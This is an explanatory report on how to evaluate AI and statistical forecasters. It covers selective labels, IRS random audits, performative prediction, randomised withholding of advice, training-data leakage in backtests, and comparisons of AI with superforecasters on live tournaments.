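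The first judge is much more accurate than the second, with 240 more correct findings of liability and 160 fewer false ones. She looks slightly stricter because her total is 80 higher. At least 400 decisions differ between the two judges, so a researcher who attributed the difference in results to 80 extra findings would be badly wrong. An auditor comparing two ministry panels with different levels of skill could make the same mistake.

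### Weighting and bounds

Weighting uses the cases officials accepted to represent similar cases they refused. Suppose the officials used their discretion instead of a lottery and funded 20 of the 100 programmes rated at 40%. Seven of the 20 (35%) overran, which makes the forecast look slightly too high.

The records show that officials preferred experienced contractors. Of the 20 funded programmes, 16 had experienced contractors, and 4 of those (25%) overran. The other 4 had new contractors, and 3 of those (75%) overran. But only 40 of all 100 programmes had experienced contractors. Applying the two overrun rates to the full group gives (0.4 × 25%) + (0.6 × 75%) = 55%, so the forecast now looks too low.

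This correction works only if the records contain everything that affected both the officials' choice and the outcome. If officials also favoured managers they trusted and never wrote that down, the risk for the refused programmes was probably even higher than 55%. Weighting also requires that officials funded some programmes of every kind. Here the estimate depends heavily on four programmes with new contractors, and if officials had funded none of those, the auditor would have had no outcomes to weight for that group.

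*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. Such "doubly robust" methods give a sound estimate if either the weights or the outcome model is right, but this one still assumes that only recorded factors determined which cases people accepted. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when this assumption holds. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill in some of the missing outcomes, for example by assuming that a case everyone rejects would have gone badly. If all the officials refused a programme because an AI system rated it as risky, using their agreement to check the system's forecast would be circular.

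An auditor can instead ask experts who have not seen the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients after a cardiac arrest, some of whom never have the chance to show whether they would have recovered. It scores forecasts in the usual way when the outcome is certain and compares them with experts' estimates when it is not. A ministry could ask cost engineers whether a refused programme would have overrun. The auditor should report experts' answers separately from observed outcomes because they are opinions.

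Bounds require fewer assumptions, but give a range instead of a single answer. Of the 100 programmes rated at 40%, officials funded 20, and 7 overran. The overall share is 7% if none of the other 80 would have overrun, and 87% if all of them would have. The auditor can narrow this range by assuming that the refused programmes were between one and two times as risky as the funded ones. The share then lies between 35% and 63%, which still includes the 40% forecast. If she allows them to be up to three times as risky, the upper limit returns to 87%.

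*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops similar bounds for cases where unrecorded factors affect both the decision and the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives bounds when the decision-maker may know more than the records contain. It gives exact estimates only under the two conditions that weighting needs. So newer statistical methods make better use of the available outcomes, but they still need either a lottery or an assumption that nobody can check from the records.

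### How random tax audits exposed an error in choosing cases

The IRS has run something like the ministry's lottery for years. Alongside its ordinary audits, it examines a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 780,627 ordinary audits of returns for 2014 and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

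"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated the disparity in two ways, one likely to give too low a figure and the other too high, and checked this reasoning against North Carolina voter records, which include race.

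Much of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for people with children. A computer program chose most of the EITC returns that were audited, and it did not use race. The ordinary audits could reveal the disparity but not its cause, because they covered only returns the IRS had chosen. The random audits showed what the IRS would have found on the returns it didn't choose, so Elzayn and colleagues could simulate different ways of choosing returns. The table gives the share of claimants each method would audit, using the more cautious estimate of the disparity.

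| How the IRS chooses EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underpayment of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS doesn't know the true amounts before an audit, so it could use only the methods based on predictions. Choosing audits by predicted overclaimed credits produces almost the same disparity as the IRS's actual choices, while choosing them by predicted total underpayment reverses it. The largest underpayments mostly came from people who had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Black taxpayers' returns more often had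 mistakes about which children the taxpayer could claim, and those mistakes lead to large overclaims of credits.

The usual measure of success would have hidden this. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* reports that the IRS mainly judged its selection program by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct. In the simulations, 89.1% of the returns chosen for predicted overclaims had some underpayment, compared with 90.2% of those chosen for predicted total underpayment. The two methods are nearly equal by that measure, but the average underpayment was $5,952 with the first and $10,164 with the second.

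Whether this counts as an error depends partly on what the audits were for. The IRS had chosen to pursue overclaimed credits, a government priority, and the audits did find them. Audits of business income also cost about $370 per return, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. But the selection was systematically wrong if judged by unpaid tax found per return. The predictions also made the disparity larger than the policy required, since choosing returns by true overclaims would have produced a smaller one. The details of the IRS program are confidential, so the researchers built their own version and can't say exactly how much each part of the real program contributed.

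In September 2023 Danny Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told members of Congress that the agency's internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. He said the IRS would greatly reduce postal audits focused on credits such as the EITC. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it would pilot two other ways of choosing returns to audit. In his *Prepared Remarks* (2023) to a Treasury committee, Werfel said the IRS had developed the new scoring between 2020 and 2022, so the study, first published in January 2023, can't have prompted that change.

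The division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results yet from its changes and had set no goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

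Cutting the number of audits does not correct the selection. If the IRS had halved the audits in the table without changing how it chose them, the rates would have fallen to 1.50% for Black claimants and 0.52% for others. The gap in percentage points would have halved, but Black claimants would still have faced 2.9 times the rate of others. Checking whether the new scoring has reduced that ratio requires specialists, and the IRS has fewer of them. In early 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to a GAO audit reported by The Washington Times (2026).

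### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change its own outcome, as in the earlier example of a hospital-building scheme that may have finished on budget only because a warning brought in cost controllers. Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research since then, notes that such a forecast can make itself wrong or make itself come true. Sometimes people use a forecast in order to make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors using a timely forecast of a medical condition to prevent that condition.

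The worry is older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, later scholars replied that a forecast can, in principle, equal the outcome it causes. They assumed only that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

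A numerical example shows how this works and why it offers an auditor little reassurance. Suppose a programme would have a 60% risk of overrunning if nobody supervised it. The ministry assigns cost controllers according to the forecast, and every 10 percentage points in the forecast lower the actual risk by 5 points. If the system forecasts a 60% risk, the controllers reduce it to 30%, and the forecast looks far too high. If the system forecasts 40%, the risk falls to 40%, and the forecast looks perfect.

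Retraining the system on past results has the same result. If it forecasts 60% and 30% of programmes overrun, its next forecast is 30%. The ministry then sends fewer controllers, and 45% overrun. The next forecasts are 45%, 37.5% and about 41%, and they eventually settle at 40%. An audit at that point would find excellent calibration, but the ministry could not use the 40% figure to predict how many programmes would overrun if it dismissed its controllers.

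A conventional test measures a model's average error on a fixed set of cases. Performative risk is the expected loss, or average error, of a model θ on D(θ), the distribution of cases that arise when a ministry uses θ. Changing the model therefore changes both the forecasts and the events the auditor scores them against.

Forecasts can have low performative risk and still lead to bad outcomes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect the outcome, but that such predictions are often undesirable. Suppose a ministry moves its best staff away from any programme with a forecast overrun risk above 50%. Those programmes overrun 80% of the time, while the rest overrun 20% of the time. A system that forecasts 80% for every programme and one that forecasts 20% for every programme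 are both perfectly calibrated, and both have a Brier score of 0.16. But out of 100 programmes, the first system leads to 80 overruns and the second to 20.

A system can also hide some outcomes while changing others. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker who publishes a model, accepts cases that score above a threshold and sees outcomes only for those cases. It calls retraining on the accepted cases alone a "naive solution". If the ministry retrained its system this way, each version would learn only from programmes that the previous version had approved, after officials had responded to that version's forecasts.

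### Withholding some forecasts at random

An auditor can separate a forecast's accuracy from its effects if the system produces a forecast for every case but officials see only some of them. Suppose it gives each of 100 programmes a 60% chance of overrunning. The ministry shows 50 of those forecasts, chosen at random, to the officials in charge and files the other 50 unread. Among the programmes with unread forecasts, 29 overrun, or 58%, so the 60% forecast was about right. Among the others, 14 overrun, or 28%, so the warnings seem to have prevented about 15 overruns. If the ministry had shown officials every forecast, an auditor would have compared 60% with about 28% and recommended lowering the forecasts, which would have weakened warnings that were working.

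Randomly withholding advice also helps when the decision determines which outcomes can be observed, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They asked whether advice reduces the number of wrong decisions, including refusals of programmes that would have stayed within budget. Nobody can count those refusals directly, but the auditor can still compare decisions made with advice to decisions made without it.

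Suppose the ministry randomly divides 200 proposals into two groups of 100 and shows officials the AI forecast for only one group. With the forecast, officials fund 60 programmes, of which 12 overrun and 48 stay within budget. Without it, they fund 70, of which 20 overrun and 50 stay within budget. Because the division was random, about the same number of proposals in each group should stay within budget if funded. Let G be that unknown number.

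With the forecast, officials make 12 + (G − 48) = G − 36 wrong decisions. Without it, they make 20 + (G − 50) = G − 30. The forecast therefore prevents 6 wrong decisions per 100, whatever G is. The auditor knows this difference but not the total number of wrong decisions in either group. The difference could easily be due to chance, because reliably detecting an effect of this size would take more than 2,000 proposals in each group.

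Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a risk assessment, based on the defendant's age and criminal history, in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided another 943 without it. The judge's decision matched the assessment's recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the others, so the assessment had some influence, but it did not significantly improve the decisions. Following the recommendation automatically tended to be worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have offended. A language model also did worse than the judge, though that result is from 2024 and may not apply to current models.

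Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favourable conclusion about judges. In the bail decisions they studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This doesn't directly contradict the Wisconsin study, which assessed all decisions rather than only overrides. Together, the two findings suggest that a ministry should test its own officials with its own system before deciding who should have the final say.

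The Wisconsin method assumes that advice affects the outcome only through the decision. The assumption was plausible there because defendants did not know whether the judge had seen an assessment. In a ministry, an official might fund a programme and also tell its manager about the AI's warning, and the manager might then control costs more tightly. G would then differ between the two groups, and the calculation would fail. The auditor would have to compare final results, such as total overspending, instead of counting right and wrong decisions.

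Withholding a warning is hard to justify when lives are at stake and people have good reason to believe it works. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also complicate it. A ministry could reduce this conflict by withholding forecasts only for small programmes, where an overrun costs little.

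### Staggered introduction and conditional forecasts

A ministry that plans to give the system to every department can still estimate its effect by staggering the rollout. It could choose half the departments at random to start in January and have the rest start a year later. The system would make forecasts for both groups from January, but nobody would read the second group's forecasts during that first year. Suppose the overrun rate falls from 45% to 35% in the first group and from 44% to 42% in the second. The second group's fall suggests that 2 of the first group's 10 points had some other cause, so the system appears to have lowered the rate by 8 points.

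This comparison fails if the departments that start first differ in ways that affect the trend. Enthusiastic departments often volunteer to go first, and they may have been improving already. Departments still waiting may also copy the cost controls their neighbours adopt, which would make the effect look too small. Randomising the order in which departments start solves the first problem but not the second.

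Some researchers instead compare cases just above and just below a threshold. If the ministry sends cost controllers whenever a forecast reaches 40%, programmes rated at 39% and 41% should be similar except for the controllers. But an official who wants to avoid the controllers might reword the question until the system gives 39%. A record of every request would reveal this.

The ministry could also ask for a separate forecast for each policy option. The system might give a programme a 60% risk of overrunning with ordinary supervision and a 30% risk with cost controllers. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) similarly treats the forecast as a cause of the outcome and the use of a model as an intervention. Conditional forecasts are more useful to a minister, who needs to know what the controllers would achieve. They also remove the ambiguity in a low overrun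 rate, because the auditor can compare it with the forecast for the action the ministry took.

The forecast for the option officials reject can never be checked against an outcome, however, and officials don't choose between options at random. Suppose they send controllers only to programmes whose managers they distrust, and 45% of those overrun. The system may have been right that 30% of ordinary programmes would overrun with controllers, but its forecast will look too optimistic because officials sent controllers to the worst cases. To check the claimed 30-point benefit, the ministry could use a lottery to decide which programmes get controllers when officials have no strong preference.

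### When the recorded outcome measures the wrong thing

These designs all assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters, but that assumption can fail. Elzayn and colleagues report that Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) traced racial disparities in health care to an algorithm that predicted spending on patients instead of their health. Spending is easy to find in the records and is usually higher for sicker patients, but it also depends on whether people can get care.

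Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, and each patient needs care worth £10,000 a year. Patients in the first group receive all of it, but those in the second live far from a hospital and receive only £7,000 worth. If a system forecasts exactly these amounts, an audit against spending will find no error. But if the health service offers extra help to anyone with predicted costs above £8,000, nobody in the second group will get it. An auditor can find the fault only by comparing the forecasts with a direct measure of health, such as test results.

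Test results can have the same weakness if doctors test some people more often than others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who have a disease. Doctors test 90 of the sick people in the first group but only 60 in the second, and the hospital records everyone else as healthy. A system that correctly gives both groups a 10% risk will seem to overestimate the risk slightly in the first group and substantially in the second.

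The ministry's records could mislead it in a similar way. Suppose there are 100 school-building programmes in the north and 100 in the south, with serious cost problems in 40 of each. Managers in the north ask for more money, while those in the south stay within budget by leaving out the sports hall. The accounts show 40 overruns in the north and none in the south, so a system trained on them would learn to rate southern programmes as safe. The accounts are correct, so rechecking them would not reveal the mistake. The ministry would have to visit a random sample of the finished schools and compare them with the original plans.

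## Testing AI forecasters on past and on future questions

A ministry that wants to score a new AI system on its own programmes may have to wait years for the final costs. A backtest seems to remove this wait by asking the system to forecast past events as if they had not yet happened. The auditor picks 500 finished programmes, gives the system only what officials knew when each one started, and asks for the chance of a cost overrun. She can score all 500 forecasts the same afternoon and repeat the test whenever the supplier releases a new version. The forecasts can't have changed the outcomes, but she still has no outcomes for programmes the ministry refused.

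Companies that build AI forecasters use backtests for similar reasons. They give a system a snapshot of past data and see how new instructions would have changed its forecasts, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The snapshot limits only what the system can look up. The language model inside it may have learned the outcome in training, and it would keep that knowledge even after what the article calls wiping the bot's memory.

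Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches the forecaster in a backtest. It lets a system score well by remembering outcomes instead of predicting them, so a ministry could buy a system because of an excellent score and then get much worse forecasts for programmes that haven't finished.

### How outcomes leak into a backtest

A language model learns from text published up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a question was settled before then, the text may contain the answer or clues to it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) points out that later events both decide the outcome and shape what people write, so a model can pick up the answer without seeing the question. Suppose a ministry backtests a system on a housing programme that started in 2021. The ministry never published the accounts, but the model has learned from thousands of articles about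 rising building costs in 2022. It may therefore give the programme a high risk of going over budget, which nobody could have justified in 2021.

Using only questions that settled after a model's training cutoff may not keep the answers out of its training data, because the cutoff dates that suppliers give are approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It normally answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data included the meeting, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit by October and the model may have guessed the day. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few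 months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only questions that settled after the model's release.

A system that searches the web can find an outcome that its model never learned. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but pages often change while keeping their old date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting the results to the months before the announcement. One result was dated January 2024 but mentioned the prize. Search engines also use present-day knowledge to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

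Databases can cause the same trouble. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A ministry running a backtest should likewise supply the growth figures that officials had at the time, not the revised ones.

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away answers even if the system has no later information. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was already known to be no. A system that knows the date of the backtest can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way.

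Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different fault. They tend to be about things that happened, because that is mostly what newspapers report. One such set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that in advance. In Paleka and colleagues' admittedly subjective judgment, over 90% of the set was too specific in this way.

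The ministry could make a related mistake by using only programmes with closed accounts. Suppose 100 programmes started in 2022. Sixty have closed their accounts, and 15 of those overran. The other 40 are still running, and 30 of them will overrun. The true overrun rate is 45%, but a backtest on the closed programmes would favour a system that forecasts 25%. The auditor should choose a starting year early enough that every programme has finished.

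Paleka and colleagues argue that researchers can't rule out leakage as an explanation for the good scores in earlier research, though they don't claim to have proved that leakage is the cause. A ministry that sees only a supplier's backtest can't rule it out either.

### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

A common way to check for leakage is to compare a system's scores on questions that settled before its cutoff with its scores on questions that settled after. The table illustrates this with invented Brier scores, where lower is better.

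| | Settled before the cutoff | Settled after the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 worse |
| Human crowd | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.01 worse |
| System compared with crowd | 0.05 better | 0.01 worse | 0.06 worse |

The crowd also did slightly worse after the cutoff, so the later questions were probably a little harder. After adjusting for that, the system's performance on the older questions still appears inflated by 0.06. If leakage caused all of the inflation, the system would have scored 0.18 on those questions without it, slightly worse than the crowd.

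But part of the 0.06 may reflect fresher knowledge. A model's information goes out of date after its cutoff, while the crowd can read the news every day. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that settled at least 30 days after the models' stated cutoffs, so the models should not have learned any outcomes. Relative to the crowd, four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. Stale knowledge could therefore account for the entire gap in the illustration.

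Collecting more questions doesn't solve this. Zhang and Stadie prove that such scores are consistent with any amount of leakage, from none to the most that the scale allows. In the illustration, leakage could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88, because the system's score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1. The auditor needs further information, either about the cutoff date or from another model.

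If she knows the date when the training data ends, she can compare questions that settled just before it with questions that settled just after. Leakage should stop abruptly at that date, while knowledge goes out of date gradually. Suppose the system beats the crowd by 0.03 in the last weeks before the cutoff and by 0.01 in the first weeks after it. The sudden drop of 0.02 suggests leakage, and a gradual decline accounts for the rest of the 0.06.

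This reasoning assumes that the stated cutoff date is right, that the model had no search tools or later training, and that its accuracy without leakage would not have changed suddenly at the cutoff. The result applies only near the cutoff, and leakage could be greater for older events because writers have had more time to describe them.

Alternatively, the auditor can run a similar model whose training ended before any of the questions settled. If that model's advantage over the crowd shrinks by 0.04 between the two periods, she subtracts this from 0.06, estimates leakage at 0.02, and reports an adjusted score of 0.14 instead of 0.12. This method assumes that both models would lose accuracy at the same rate without leakage. A much weaker model may make little use of fresh knowledge, so its accuracy would fall less and the leakage estimate would be too high.

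Zhang and Stadie created leakage on purpose to test these methods where they knew the answer. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same amount of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. Each question had between 0 and 64 documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents improved it by about 0.04, and 64 improved it by 0.063. Questions with no documents showed no detectable improvement.

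The jump at the cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with leakage and 0.012 for the copy without it, so the test found the problem at the right date. But it overstated the inflation, which actually averaged 0.024 per question. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no", which made its later forecasts worse and the jump larger.

Leakage also helped most on questions that the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. In the experiment, the improvement was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. Suppose a forecast made without leakage gives a programme a 20% risk of overrunning, and it overruns, for a score of 0.64. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16. That is three quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would bring. If the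 forecast without leakage had been 90%, perfect memory could have improved the score by only 0.01. A backtest may therefore exaggerate a system's ability most on surprising events, which are the ones a ministry would most like to predict.

Zhang and Stadie mostly found no significant leakage in commercial models. Four leading models showed no jump at their own cutoffs when compared with models from other companies. Using the method with a matched model, they also found nothing significant in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. But the tests could reliably detect only inflation of at least roughly 0.05 to 0.11, so they would probably have missed the 0.02 in the illustration.

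OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the exception. Zhang and Stadie compared its backtest with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the events, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). One side of the cutoff had only 60 questions, and the result depends on the stated date being right to within about a month. The comparison with other companies' models gave a jump of 0.034, which could be chance. This is fair evidence of leakage in one set of questions, but not a good estimate of how much leakage would inflate results on another set.

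### Checking the date of each claim

An auditor can also look for leakage in the explanation a system gives for its forecast. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into separate claims and find the earliest date anyone could have known each one. They then rerun the model with different combinations of claims to measure how much each claim affects the forecast. The leaked share is the part of the claims' total effect that comes from claims no one could have known by the forecast date.

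Suppose a system forecasts that a bridge will go over budget, citing the contractor's poor record, a difficult site and a strike. If the strike began after the forecast date and accounts for 30% of the claims' influence on the forecast, the leaked share is 30%.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions that settled before the models' cutoffs and 827 that settled afterwards. The table gives the range of leaked shares across the models.

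| How the model made its forecasts | Outcome possibly in the training data | Outcome too recent for the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use only information from before the forecast date | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Also given a web search with a date filter | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Web search, with leaked claims removed | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

For the recent questions, the models could not have learned the outcomes in training, so nearly all of the 17% to 19% must have come from pages that got past the date filter. Search did improve accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5-35B, it lowered the Brier score on the older questions from 0.195 to 0.146. Removing the leaked claims raised the score to 0.161, so about 70% of the apparent gain from searching remained.

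How much a backtest exaggerates depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model three more tasks: predicting US Supreme Court decisions, estimating basketball players' salaries, and ranking shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020. A perfect score on each task is 1, but the scales differ. Ranking the shares at random would score about 0.5.

| Task | Leaked share with search alone | Leaked share after the check | Score with search alone | Score after the check |
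|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court decisions | 32.5% | 5.9% | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Basketball salaries | 61.7% | 12.8% | 0.889 | 0.695 |
| Share returns | 73.3% | 12.2% | 0.724 | 0.613 |

Court decisions depend largely on laws and precedents that were available in advance, so later information added little. On 1 December 2019, nobody could have foreseen the pandemic's effect on share prices, and removing the leaked claims roughly halved the model's advantage over random ranking. Budget overruns from the high-inflation years probably resemble share prices more than court decisions.

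Zhang and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as a measure of contamination, though the check might also have removed some legitimate evidence. More seriously, the method can examine only what the explanation contains. If a model moves its forecast towards an outcome it remembers but gives other reasons, the leaked share could be zero. An auditor can therefore use the method to find leakage in a backtest, but not to rule it out.

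### How live tests work

A live test scores forecasts made before the outcome exists, so the answer can't be in the model's training data or search results. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, and Zhang and Stadie recommend it for anyone who can wait for the outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events such as elections. The organisers create "dataset" questions by filling in templates from databases, such as whether violent incidents in a region will increase. They draw a new set of questions every two weeks, and Epoch AI notes that their software collects questions and outcomes every night. Entrants submit probabilities, which the organisers keep unchanged and score as the outcomes arrive. A new system can appear in a preliminary ranking after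 about ten days, once at least 225 of its dataset questions have settled, but it must wait 50 days for the main ranking.

The forecasting platform Metaculus launched a similar service, FutureEval, in February 2026. FutureEval gives major AI models the same prompt and tracks their scores, which helps separate the quality of a model from that of the software around it (Metaculus, 2026). In separate bot tournaments, developers enter complete forecasting systems and compete for $175,000 a year. Metaculus compares the results with forecasts from its users and selected professionals. In its first AI tournament, in 2024, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the last forecast counted.

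Contest organisers need questions whose answers nobody can dispute later. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) contrasts "Will 2027 be especially hot?" with a question about whether a specific NASA dataset will show 2027 as the warmest year on record. AI systems can enter that contest, and Metaculus will publish its own AI forecasts for every question.

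### How AI forecasters compare with people

The usual human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The researchers projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

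By July the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. On the preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

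A "statistically indistinguishable" result leaves room for a real difference in either direction. The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions, and the organisers have to estimate how the two groups would compare on the same ones. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, emphasises this weakness. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

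Other tests give people and AI the same questions. Professional forecasters still beat the bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. But Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to "exhibition results" and says they don't prove that AI and human forecasters are equal. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. It adds that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

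The best specialised systems are therefore probably about as accurate as the best human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months. AI forecasters have improved so much that a ministry would be wrong to dismiss their forecasts because of results from 2024 or 2025.

Part of the success on market questions may come from people, though, because ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, which already combines many human forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, as of 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they received, so an entrant who copied the price would have done better than most. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had reliably beaten the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

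### What a tournament result leaves open

A ministry has no prediction market price to consult when it forecasts the cost of a flood barrier, so a system that does well by adjusting such prices might do much worse on that question. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system adds to the crowd's forecast. The ministry's questions also depend on contracts and internal reports that are never available to systems in tournaments.

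Public tests contain an odd mix of questions. In an early version of ForecastBench, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict. A high average score on such a set is weak evidence that an AI can forecast school building needs or tax revenue. Still, some institutions are already buying AI forecasts. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

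A forecaster may also win a single tournament through a lucky bet. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with two equally likely winners. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25. Another answers with certainty that one party will win, so she has an even chance of scoring 0 or 1. Her expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad. But if several entrants make such bets, one of them will probably come first. Results from several separate periods would expose this kind of luck.

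Long-term forecasts remain largely untested, because researchers would have to wait decades for the answers. There is also little evidence on conditional forecasts, such as how many programmes would overrun if the ministry halved its staff of cost controllers. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The systems may have improved since, and the institute is preparing a new test.

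A score measures a complete system at a particular time. Cassi's entry combines several models and has its own process for searching and filtering information. If a ministry uses one of those models in an ordinary chat window, Cassi's score does not apply. It also may not apply after the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the search tool, even if the product keeps its name.

### Running a live test inside the ministry

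The ministry can answer some of these questions by testing the system alongside its existing advice before anyone relies on it.

1. **Choose the questions by a fixed rule.** The auditor might include every programme due for a quarterly review and ask whether its spending will exceed the quarter's plan by more than 5%. She writes down how each question will settle before requesting a forecast.
2. **Fix the system.** She uses the same model version, prompt, documents and search settings for every question. The documents must not contain the analysts' own forecasts, or the system could score well by copying them.
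3. **Collect both forecasts on the same day.** Analysts give their probabilities without seeing the system's. The overrun rate from earlier years serves as a baseline.
4. **File the AI forecasts unread.** Officials continue to use the existing advice, so the AI forecasts cannot change their decisions or the outcomes.
5. **Decide in advance when the test will end and what result would be good enough.** Otherwise a supporter of the system could stop the test after a lucky quarter.
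6. **Score every question.** Someone who has not seen the forecasts records the outcomes, and the auditor compares the two Brier scores question by question.

Suppose that after 120 questions the system scores 0.17 and the analysts score 0.19. If the difference between their scores on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from the system being 0.007 worse to 0.047 better. The ministry can't yet conclude that the system is better, but it has good evidence that the system isn't much worse. That might justify using the system as a second opinion, but not dismissing the analysts.

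The auditor would need about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, but only about 70 for an advantage of 0.05. She would need more if programmes tended to overrun together.

The auditor can learn little about costs three years ahead from quarterly results, so she should also ask for the long-term forecasts at the start and keep them until the outcomes are known. Meanwhile, she can check whether the system's answers are consistent with each other, which requires no outcomes.

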